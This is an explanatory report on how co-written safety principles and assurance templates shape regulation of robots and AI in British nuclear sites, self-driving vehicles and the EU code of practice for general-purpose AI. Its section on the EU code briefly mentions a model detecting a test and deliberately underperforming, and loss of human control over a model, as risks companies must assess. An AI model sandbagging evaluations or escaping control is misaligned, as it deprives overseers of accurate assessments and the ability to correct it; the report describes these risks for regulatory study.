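Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed reference assurance cases to make the common ground more usable. These are templates that a developer would adapt to its own robot. Each contains accepted practices, a structure for the argument and the expected standard of evidence. CRADLE plans to build the templates from smaller reusable parts called assurance patterns.

For example, all four of the workshop's robots need a plan for battery failure. A shared pattern might contain the claim "When its battery falls to {threshold}, the robot can still reach {safe state} without endangering {people or property}". The argument would stay the same, but the developer would have to fill in the brackets differently for each robot.

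| Robot | Plan in the workshop's example | What the developer might still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Keep the charge above a critical level | The robot will not stop where a train could hit it |
| Nuclear | Use a charging station outside the inspection room | The robot can reach the station from every inspection point |
| Underwater | Return to the surface | The robot will not come up beneath a boat |
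| Drone | Fly back to the start or land at once | Nobody is below when it lands |

Developers can use the template instead of inventing the argument themselves, and it prompts them to justify the threshold. If a phrase such as "responds appropriately to low power" replaced the four safe states, every regulator could agree to it, but the template would be too general for them to use in rejecting a bad design.

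Someone with authority also has to approve what goes in each bracketed blank. For the underwater robot, HSE might decide how to protect nearby divers, while the MCA decides how to protect passing boats. If the template named the responsible body beside each blank, the turbine company could reuse most of its evidence and know whom to ask about the rest.

Abeywickrama and colleagues expect reference cases to save time, improve quality and speed up approval. They have not yet measured these benefits, and they have an interest in the idea's success because they are developing the templates. A fair trial would give the same template to developers in two sectors and measure how much of it remained after their regulators had commented.

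## Giving the principles a status that inspectors act on

A shared template or principle changes what a developer has to show only if someone with authority uses it to judge the result. Suppose an inspector asks why the patrol robot in the waste store has no remote-control option, which the 2021 white paper recommends. The licensee must still show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it can reply that the white paper is a research document with no official status. The inspector then has to argue from first principles that the option is worth its cost. If ONR's own guidance made the same recommendation, the inspector could start from it, and the licensee would have to show that its alternative was as safe.

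Few texts gain this status at once. In its 2026 report on the second sandbox, ONR described good practice for AI on nuclear sites as "emerging" and "yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny". Licensees prefer methods that ONR already accepts, but ONR wants to see methods in use before it treats them as a benchmark. A regulator can ease this circular problem by naming texts it finds useful before it is ready to assess anyone against them.

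### Principles from three regulators

Three years after the white paper, the UK's ONR helped write a second set of principles, this time with the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC) and the United States (NRC). *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) had four principal authors, all of whom worked for the three regulators. They included Andrew White, who had co-written the white paper, and Daniel Finnigan, who had explained nuclear regulation to roboticists at the first workshop in 2018.

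The new paper covers only technologies that learn from data or experience. A patrol robot that plans its route with a conventional algorithm is autonomous but falls outside this definition, so the new paper did not simply replace the old one.

Much of the advice concerns the system around the AI. The regulators recommend using the simplest technology that suits the job, and using conventional components to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every permitted output is safe, an unexpected failure can do little harm. Like the participants in the 2023 sandbox, the regulators knew of no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail.

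They also suggested how to proceed without AI standards, which they did not expect soon. An operator that wants AI to advise staff in a reactor control room would first collect the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification. It would then identify what those standards do not cover and fill each gap with an AI technique or a conventional safeguard. Adelard had done a similar gap analysis for all of ONR's rules, whereas the operator's would cover a single system.

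The control room example also raises a problem of trust. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a neural network. They may second-guess everything it recommends, or come to accept everything and stop being an effective backup. The regulators therefore want designers to decide how an operator takes control from the AI and when control may return to it.

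The regulators also warn against reusing a model without reassessing it, even if the only change is moving a fire-detecting camera system from an auxiliary building to a room full of safety equipment.

### The grid of autonomy and consequence

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much the AI decides for itself and how serious its failure would be.

| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with human supervision or none |
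|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: software that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: AI that optimises the control or protection of a plant |
| Failure has little or no direct effect | Region 1: the most freedom to deploy | Region 2: more need to maintain the model, and less time to correct its mistakes |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether anyone can check the output in time. An engineer can review an AI-assisted design for weeks before anyone builds it, but a person may not have time to check a control command before it takes effect. In region 4, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must deal with its failures.

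An application can also be riskier than its place on the grid suggests. The regulators describe AI that analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine may then trip more often, and each trip may shut down the reactor and place a demand on its safety systems. Suppose those systems fail once in 10,000 demands. If trips rise from one a year to three, the expected frequency of a trip with failed protection rises from once in 10,000 years to about once in 3,300, even though the AI only gives advice about the turbine and the safety systems are unchanged.

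The grid helps people discuss which uses need more scrutiny, but unlike SORA, the drone regulators' method, it does not specify how much evidence to collect. The nuclear regulators also do not say how to quantify the risk.

The verbs are weak too. For example, the regulators write that "consideration should be given" to automatic monitoring for changes in the data. An operator could consider it, reject it and still have followed the advice. Even if Parliament made the paper compulsory, an inspector would struggle to refuse a system because of that sentence. Writers need to choose wording that fits the status they want their text to have.

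### From a disclaimer to a reading list

In a disclaimer on the second page, the regulators state that the paper should not be treated as requirements or guidance from any of them. If they later need rules or guidance on AI, each will follow its usual procedures. They also warn that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the others.

The disclaimer let the regulators publish what they already agreed on without changing any country's rules. The three countries regulate differently, so changing the rules in all of them would have taken three formal processes. The drawback is that a developer who follows the paper closely has no promise of acceptance from any of the regulators.

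ONR still gave the paper some practical standing. ONR's technical director signed it in August 2024, whereas the white paper listed three ONR staff as authors. In April 2026, ONR included the signed paper in an annex to the sandbox report, among documents that were "already shaping the form of good practice". The report also reproduced the grid and used it to explain one of the project's aims, to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and low consequence towards the centre.

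The annex lists six entries. Four are texts that ONR or the Environment Agency wrote or commissioned:

- the three-regulator paper
- Adelard's 2021 study
- Adelard's 2026 research
- a 2024 review for the Environment Agency of digital and robotic innovation, which found that the agency's principles could mostly accommodate these technologies with minor changes for clarity

The other two come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body whose guide draws heavily on the existing standard for programmable safety systems.

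A place on this list still falls short of recognition as relevant good practice. ONR chose documents that participants had found informative, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. A licensee could cite the list to show that it had read sensible material, but not to prove that following that material was enough.

### Tracing the white paper

ONR helped write the 2021 white paper but does not include it in the list or mention it anywhere else in the sandbox report. ONR and the other two regulators did not cite it in their 2024 paper either, even though White was an author of both papers. Neglect is one possible explanation for these omissions, but there are several others.

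The simplest explanation is a difference in scope. The sandbox dealt with supervised machine learning that interprets images, while the white paper deals mainly with robots that make decisions. This explains a lot but not everything, because ONR listed the Environment Agency's review, which also covers robots.

The white paper also gave little guidance on training data, one of the sandbox's hardest topics. Adelard's studies and York's AMLAS procedure were more useful.

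A document missing from the annex may still have been used. AMLAS is not one of the six entries, but the sandbox participants had a session on it, and ONR refers to it elsewhere in the report.

People can also carry ideas from one text to another without a citation. The conventional limits on AI output in the three-regulator paper resemble the white paper's governor, and White may have brought the idea from one to the other. But ONR was already teaching the separation of control from protection in 2018, so both papers may be repeating an older rule. The three regulators did not adopt the white paper's most distinctive advice, which was to use formal methods on the most critical software.

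The clearest use of the white paper so far is the mock safety case for the pond robot, but the two texts share an author, Louise Dennis. Stronger evidence of use would come from the guides that inspectors use, or from the safety case of a robot working on a licensed site. Licensees seldom publish their safety cases in full, so a principle could be in regular use with little public record of it. The omissions show that the white paper did not become ONR's standard reference on AI, though inspectors and developers may still use it.

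### What the 2026 draft gives inspectors

Inspectors work from the Safety Assessment Principles, so they would be more likely to act on a new principle if it appeared there than if it appeared on a reading list. ONR (2025) planned to publish a revised edition in summer 2026, but it did not open the consultation until 27 July and moved the final version to December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

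The draft's risk levels show how a text without legal force can direct an inspector's work. For each kind of accident, ONR sets two frequencies. If the estimated frequency is above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable and inspectors give it significant attention. If it is below the lower one and the estimate is credible, they should not ask for further improvements. For an accident that would give someone on the site a dose of 2 to 20 millisieverts, the two frequencies are once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years.

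Suppose the patrol robot could expose a worker to 5 millisieverts by breaking open a drum. It heads for a drum by mistake ten times a year, and its guard fails to stop it one time in 1,000. The accident frequency is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years. This falls between the two levels, so the inspector would ask what more the licensee could reasonably do. A guard that failed one time in 10,000 would bring the frequency down to the lower level, and the inspector would have little reason to ask for more. The white paper gives inspectors nothing comparable for judging when a licensee has done enough.

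The rest of the draft leaves more to inspectors' judgement. ONR calls most of the principles "a source of potential good practice", and inspectors choose which ones apply to each case. They should look for an overall balance of safety rather than apply every principle rigidly.

The draft has a principle on "programmable safety systems". This term replaces "computer-based safety systems" and also covers programmable logic chips (ONR, 2026). Under the principle, which does not mention AI, dutyholders should take appropriate measures against systematic faults. These are errors built into a design, so they can affect every copy of it at once.

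The draft principle partly answers Adelard's criticism of the "two-legged" approach to software, because it briefly states the purpose of each leg. Good production minimises systematic faults, and independent assessment builds confidence that the developer has minimised them. The extent of the assessment depends on how much reliability the dutyholder claims. The draft also no longer requires a "complete" check of the software, though more detailed guidance could reintroduce that requirement.

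The draft also lets the dutyholder add a different kind of system when nobody can demonstrate the reliability of a single one. This lowers the reliability target for each system, as long as the same fault could not affect both. A developer could use this to justify a learned component alongside a conventional one. The developer would probably still base most of the reliability claim on the conventional system, because even a reduced target for the learned component would require evidence.

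The draft also makes explicit that ONR generally expects automatic safety measures to be more reliable than manual ones, an assumption Adelard had questioned. The assumption is reasonable for a pressure switch but less so for a neural network.

Under the draft, a dutyholder that uses AI to generate part of a safety case should check that the material is suitable and tell the reader if the AI had a substantial influence on the content or analysis. ONR used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the new principles.

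The draft's eight references include neither the white paper nor the three-regulator paper. This tells us little about what ONR thinks of them, because all eight are publications by the IAEA, ONR or other British public bodies. ONR's drafting policy, however, makes dedicated principles for autonomous robots unlikely. ONR wants the principles to be technology-neutral, and has removed even those for the graphite cores of Britain's gas-cooled reactors, a long-standing nuclear technology.

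Advice on robots is more likely to go into the technical assessment guides, where Adelard had found most of the difficulty. The guides would also suit a young technology better, because ONR has scheduled the next review of the principles for January 2032. ONR is open to revising the principles sooner, and its consultation asked which future technologies an earlier revision should cover.

### A statement that Parliament required

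Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The secretary must then have "particular regard" to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely on public roads.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. They should improve road safety for everyone and interact safely with other road users and the emergency services. They should drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and their designers should take account of where the vehicles will operate.

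Under the Act, the secretary must write the principles so that vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will improve road safety overall. The department chose the minimum level, which is to be as safe as these drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, but industry respondents objected that nobody had defined or measured one and that it would not match a planned United Nations regulation.

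The chosen standard is also hard to measure. Participants in public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but they could describe how they expected such a driver to behave. The department therefore based the principles on behaviour. The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles have adapted the framework for driving examiners, so an assessor can watch how a vehicle deals with a cyclist or a wet road.

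The department rejected a numerical target because early deployments will be too small to test one. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. A company would need about 30 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its vehicles are no worse. Fifty vehicles each driving 60,000 miles a year would take ten years to cover that distance. The department also had doubts about local crash records, which would make any benchmark less reliable.

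The department's own evidence shows how difficult the comparison is. The department cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, that reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a vehicle could do much better than average and still be worse than a careful and competent driver.

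Statutory status does not make the principles clearer or more complete. An assessor cannot determine by testing a single vehicle before deployment whether it will "improve road safety in Great Britain for all", because that depends on how a whole fleet performs. The department left cyber security and explainability to other parts of the regulatory system. The duty to have regard to the principles is also weaker than a duty to follow them, though a minister who ignored them could expect a challenge in court.

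The Act requires the secretary to publish an assessment each year of how self-driving vehicles have performed, including how far their performance is consistent with the principles. No one has a similar duty to find out whether robots built according to the nuclear white paper are any safer.

This route takes time. The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, recommended a published safety standard in January 2022 after a four-year review. The department gathered evidence in 2025 and began consulting on a draft in June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation* (2026). By comparison, the nuclear researchers and ONR took less than three years from their first workshop to a published paper.

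The department wrote the draft and asked others for evidence and comments, so academics could influence the text but did not help write it. This makes the minister clearly responsible for the text, but it gives specialists less opportunity to correct a principle before it becomes official policy.

### Signs of real use

Downloads, launch events and citations show that people have heard of a text. To find out whether it affects decisions, a reader can look for evidence that it has changed what somebody asked for, built or refused. For the nuclear white paper, the signs might look like this:

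| Sign | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Inspectors have it in their instructions | A technical assessment guide refers to one of the principles |
| Inspectors apply it | An ONR assessment compares an actual robot with a principle |
| Outsiders can use it | A developer with no connection to the authors builds a safety case on it |
| Departures need a reason | A safety case explains why the robot has no remote-control option |
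| It changes designs | A licensee adds a governor or rejects a robot because of a principle |
| Someone keeps it up to date | A new edition corrects principles that failed in practice |

Use by outsiders is especially informative because authors have reason to cite their own work and can fill gaps in the text from memory. The three-regulator paper has the same weakness as the white paper, since ONR helped write it and then put it on the reading list. It would be a stronger sign if a Canadian or American licensee used the grid to decide how closely to supervise an AI system and a regulator accepted or disputed the result.

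It is also useful to check whether a text was the reason for a decision. A licensee may install a remote-control link because its operators asked for one and add a reference to the white paper afterwards. Dated design records can help to show whether the white paper prompted the change, particularly if an early version of the robot lacked the link and the review that added it cites the principle.

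The evidence should be easier to find for self-driving vehicles. If the transport secretary refuses or restricts a vehicle and publishes reasons that cite a particular principle, other manufacturers will know what that principle requires. If every application succeeds and the reasons only repeat the ten headings, the statement will have legal status but little visible effect on what companies build.

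## Keeping the regulator independent while it helps to write

ONR's inspectors may find it awkward to reject a safety case that follows a principle their colleagues helped to write. Suppose the patrol robot's governor shares a computer with the classifier it checks, which the 2021 white paper permits but ONR's ordinary rules discourage. An inspector can still refuse the design, but the licensee can point out that three of the inspector's colleagues signed the white paper. An inspector who is unsure may then accept the design.

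The researchers have a different conflict of interest. A scientist whose grant depends on robots being used at nuclear sites has a reason to write principles that robots can meet. Even an honest scientist might choose examples that suit the robots, or change a "should" to a "could" in a late draft.

### What research on capture has measured

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Under the stricter test that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), regulation is captured only if it repeatedly departs from the public interest because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A text that merely happens to please companies does not meet this test.

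In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does because they identify with its people, respect them or know them well. This form of capture is the most relevant to co-writing, because inspectors and developers spend months in the same room.

Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 American standards for toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Before the US Environmental Protection Agency published its draft rules, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups had. Industry therefore had far more opportunity to shape the drafts before public interest groups saw them, although the number of contacts does not measure influence.

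Jason and Susan Yackee looked at influence more directly in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules and found that only comments from business affected the final text. The effect grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. The changes may sometimes have improved the rules, since companies often know the technical details best.

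The closest American equivalent to co-writing is negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the affected parties draft a rule together. Cary Coglianese found in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that it neither saved much time nor reduced lawsuits. He did not measure whether industry obtained weaker rules, the most important question about regulatory capture.

### Who paid, and who was missing

Public grants paid for much of the British nuclear work, which avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. But the programmes also aimed to get new technology into use.

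| Work | Main funding | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| RAIN, the programme behind the white paper | £12 million from UK Research and Innovation | Make robots commonplace in the nuclear industry |
| 2023 sandbox | £170,950 from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, plus industry money for Adelard's work | The fund encourages business innovation and growth |
| 2025–26 sandbox | A Regulatory Innovation Office fund for regulators' AI work | Speed up the safe use of AI on nuclear sites |

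Adelard's job in the 2023 sandbox was to support the project "from an industry perspective", and an industry steering group supplied the governance framework. ONR and the Environment Agency reported that Adelard's role helped develop "a joint purpose between regulators and industry". A joint purpose makes workshops productive, but it might also start cultural capture. The results give little sign of leniency, however, as the regulators still recommended that safety cases assume the AI component will fail wherever its failure could have significant consequences.

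ONR was more open about its ambitions in its bid for the second sandbox, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025). It wanted a contractor with experience of supporting the government's "pro-innovation growth agenda" and a record of changing attitudes to AI. The contractor also had to be commercially neutral, and ONR told the funder it had no preconceptions about the outcome. A regulator can want more AI in general and still judge each system fairly, but ONR's criteria for the contractor favoured one that already wanted more AI too.

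The 2023 report thanks 25 organisations, including regulators, licensees, universities and government bodies. The list includes no trade union, community group or environmental charity. ONR expected licensees, other regulators and the contractor to take part in the second sandbox. Workers may have attended as employees of a licensee, but that is different from having a representative who can disagree with the employer. Participants in that sandbox discussed whether radiographers would lose their skills if AI screened most of the films, and the radiographers' union would probably have had views on this.

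### Four safeguards and their weaknesses

ONR said in 2026 that a team separate from the sandbox team would assess any real application. This helps because an inspector who did not write a text has less reason to defend it. But Britain has few specialists in both nuclear safety and AI. Andrew White, who co-wrote both the white paper and the three-regulator paper, heads the specialists most likely to assess an autonomous robot, so the separate team could include people who report to him. Barring authors from supervising such assessments would prevent this but might leave ONR without the expertise it needs. The 2023 report asserted that the regulators remained independent of industry but did not describe a separate team.

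The regulators said that the findings of the 2023 sandbox were "not formal regulatory positions", but that the work would inform their approach to AI. A licensee can therefore reasonably treat such findings as a hint of what that approach will be.

ONR's 2025 bid shows how hard it is for a regulator to give useful hints without making promises. ONR proposed to explore a framework for rating the "regulatory readiness" of an AI system for a particular use, based on factors such as its failure modes and independent safeguards. The ratings would let dutyholders adopt AI "with far greater certainty". ONR also wanted to find out whether it could reduce uncertainty without undermining its later assessment of the safety case. These aims conflict because a good rating gives a dutyholder much certainty only if inspectors feel bound by it, in which case they have partly decided the case in advance.

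Readers of the white paper can look up its authors' employers and research interests, but they cannot see who lost an argument over the wording. ONR published its 2025 bid but redacted the sum it asked for. Disclosing authorship and funding also only warns readers about a conflict of interest and does not remove it.

ONR invited operators, industry bodies and the public to comment on its 2026 draft principles, but the white paper mentions no such step. Even an open consultation comes after the drafters have chosen the structure and most of the wording. A licensee can also have paid specialists write its reply, while a local group may have to rely on volunteers.

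### The case that British regulators are too cautious

All four safeguards are based on the assumption that the main danger is a regulator becoming too lenient. An official review reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November 2025. The prime minister had asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of Britain's competition regulator, to find ways to build nuclear projects faster without compromising safety. His *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) blamed much of the delay and cost on risk aversion and on rules that put process before outcome.

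His central argument is that incentives lead both regulators and dutyholders to add precautions. The system punishes a regulator for an accident but does not reward it when a safe project finishes early. Many dutyholders face little competition, so they have little financial reason to resist an unnecessary precaution. The precautions used in one project then become the good practice expected of the next.

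The Review's best evidence is a radiation target for members of the public. ONR sets a dose below which its inspectors should not spend more time on a safety case. The calculation starts from a risk of death of one in a million a year and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, which is 135 times the regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Defenders reply that inspectors use such a target only to decide when to stop pressing for lower doses. Fingleton answers that dutyholders and regulators treat it as a level to achieve.

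Other examples involve money. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection. An inspector assessing a Japanese reactor design questioned the position of the fuel pool. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp, and ONR eventually accepted the original design.

The Review found that one dutyholder rejected modular manufacturing partly because it believed the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked. An early conversation might have prevented this, which is a good argument for regulators to take part in workshops and help write joint texts. The Review also found that dutyholders treat guidance as a list of requirements because following it is easier than arguing. A co-written principle could therefore become too strict in practice. For example, a licensee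 might fit a remote-control link to a robot that doesn't benefit from one, just because ONR staff had put their names to the recommendation.

Fingleton's evidence is hard to check because he did not cite the material behind his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Selected examples also cannot show how often an inspector's caution was justified.

Fingleton's remedies also leave some doubt about independence. He insists that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions. Yet he proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation that could direct regulators on a current application at a developer's request. The Chief Nuclear Inspector would preside, but the prime minister would appoint the independent members, and the Commission would have secondary duties to promote speed, low cost and innovation. He also wants ONR and the Environment Agency to appoint internal challengers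 on important projects to question decisions that are too conservative, but he does not mention decisions that are too lax.

### What the government accepted

The UK government published its response, *Building Our Nuclear Nation*, on 13 March 2026. It accepted all 47 recommendations "in principle", according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The government said "This is not deregulation" and promised to implement everything by the end of 2027, subject to the time needed for legislation.

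The government plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth alongside risk, as Baker reports in *Overhaul of safety and environment rules will make UK ‘nuclear nation’*. Fingleton had argued that regulators could not weigh such benefits in individual decisions and that the government should do so when it defined tolerable risk. If inspectors weigh these benefits case by case, they may face more pressure to approve projects that ministers favour.

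ONR welcomed the response. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, called ONR an "enabling regulator" that looked forward to "close partnership" with government and industry, in a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. In *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), barristers at 39 Essex Chambers were more guarded, asking how much the changes might reduce regulatory independence.

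Progress has been slower than promised. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that, by late September 2026, the think tank Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. ONR has meanwhile published a policy describing relevant good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. The policy addresses Fingleton's complaint about guidance without lowering any safety target.

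### The case that governments are undermining regulators

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, sees a danger in the same push for speed. AI companies want large amounts of electricity within a few years, but a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to close this gap.

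Neither author opposes nuclear power, according to AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants*. Sofia Guerra has also worked for decades with ONR and the American and international nuclear bodies, according to AI Now Institute's *New work on AI energy infrastructure and regulatory safety*.

Their strongest argument is that nuclear power has a good safety record because of strict rules, so the record is not evidence that the rules are excessive. Complacency can build for years before an accident exposes it, as happened with the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They also object to letting interested parties influence how much risk the public should bear. People may accept some risk from a plant that supplies their homes, but a plant that supplies only a company's data centre offers them less in return.

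Most of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is American. In February 2025 the White House gave its budget office oversight of agencies that had been independent, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An order in May told the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, even if the design had no safety record. The order also required it to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf believe that both departments have reasons to want AI adopted quickly and may lack the necessary expertise. The energy department then created a pilot programme for reactors that need no NRC licence, and promised that designs it approved would have a faster route to NRC licensing later.

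These orders are good evidence that the NRC lost independence. They do not yet show that anyone has approved an unsafe reactor, so the warning about accidents remains a prediction. The argument also fits Britain less well. Fingleton mentions data centres, but he also gives energy security, climate targets and the nuclear deterrent as reasons for reform. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote before his final report was published and cited only the interim one. They accepted that over-caution could be a problem, but thought regulators should correct it in practice while keeping the established standards.

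### What the dispute means for co-written principles

The two sides agree that safety documents should help the people who control the risks. Fingleton wants safety cases that dutyholders can use in their daily work, and Guerra and Khlaaf describe licensing documents as a way to make sure that people understand the risks they control. Bloomfield (2026) similarly warns in *Understanding* that assurance may come to reward producing documents over sound judgement, particularly when AI helps to write them.

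They disagree about whether to change the standard. Fingleton wants the government to define tolerable risk and to replace the test of "gross disproportion" with a plainer test of what is proportionate. The patrol robot's second position sensor costs £10,000, two and a half times the value of the harm it averts. The licensee has to fit it under the factor of three once suggested for workers, but might not have to under the plainer test. A principle that told developers to "reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable" would then require less, even though its wording had not changed.

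A separate assessment team does not protect against this kind of change, or against a direction from the proposed Commission, because the pressure comes from government rather than from the co-authors. To counter pressure within ONR, the regulator could widen Fingleton's idea of an internal challenger. Whenever a safety case relied on a co-written principle, someone who had not helped to write it would check whether the inspector was accepting weak evidence, or demanding a needless precaution, because colleagues had endorsed the method.

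## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission, the EU's regulator, chose 13 independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and then decided whether the result was good enough. ONR had a different role in the nuclear white paper. The code sets out detailed duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is the largest attempt so far to have outside experts write assurance duties for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, with a regulator's support.

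### What the AI Act left open

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from attackers, but the Act does not specify how.

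Codes of practice under Article 56 are meant as a stopgap until Europe has a formal technical standard. The first code was due by 2 May 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies do not have to sign the code. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties, much like a British employer that departs from an approved code of practice. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach of the Act.

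### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. They were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome, and the Office also wanted a mix of genders and countries. Many were academics. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards. He and eight others wrote the chapter on safety and security.

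According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), AI Office staff gave legal advice and organised the process. They were not named as authors. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the code.

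The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment, as the European Commission's *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shows. They sent 354 responses, and the chairs published a second draft three weeks after the deadline. To read every response in that time, the chairs had to average about 17 a day while rewriting the text. The chairs acknowledged that there had been "insufficient time to produce a more detailed proposal".

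The second draft drew 336 responses. The third appeared on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and participants had 19 days to comment on it. The final version followed on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

The text became shorter during drafting, with the number of commitments on systemic risk falling from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and ten in the final version. The chairs had also planned to give each commitment detailed measures and "key performance indicators" to help track whether a company was carrying out those measures. They dropped the indicators in the third draft and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

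### What a company has to do

The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the steps a company must take if, for example, it is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

The company first writes a framework, a general plan for managing the risks of its models. The framework defines levels of risk, the protections required at each level and who is responsible for them. It also includes an estimate of when the models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

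The company then identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

It must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. One scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

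Next, the company tests the model. Its testers must draw out at least as much ability as the gang could, for example by giving the model extra tools. They must also reduce the chance that the model detects a test and deliberately does badly. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, although the estimate can be as loose as "moderate".

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company adds a safety margin to the test results and compares the total with its risk levels. Suppose the company treats any model that completes at least 50% of a set of network break-ins as high risk, and a new model completes 38%. Earlier tests underestimated such models by up to 10 percentage points, and the company expects better tools to raise the score by another 5 points after release. The total is 38 + 10 + 5 = 53%, so the company should treat the model as high risk.

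Under the EU code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. ONR's draft principles give inspectors a frequency above which an accident risk is unacceptable, but the code has no equivalent. The AI Office can therefore check fairly easily whether a company followed its own criteria. It will find it harder to establish that the criteria were strict enough, although the company has to justify them.

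If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It might filter the training data, block dangerous requests or give the model only to vetted users at first. These protections must hold up against people who try to get around them. The company then repeats the assessment.

Before release, the company prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

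The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but does not approve the model in advance. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the regulator receives the full report.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company that cannot find qualified evaluators is excused if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company gives outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than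 30 business days.

If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days to report after the company learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
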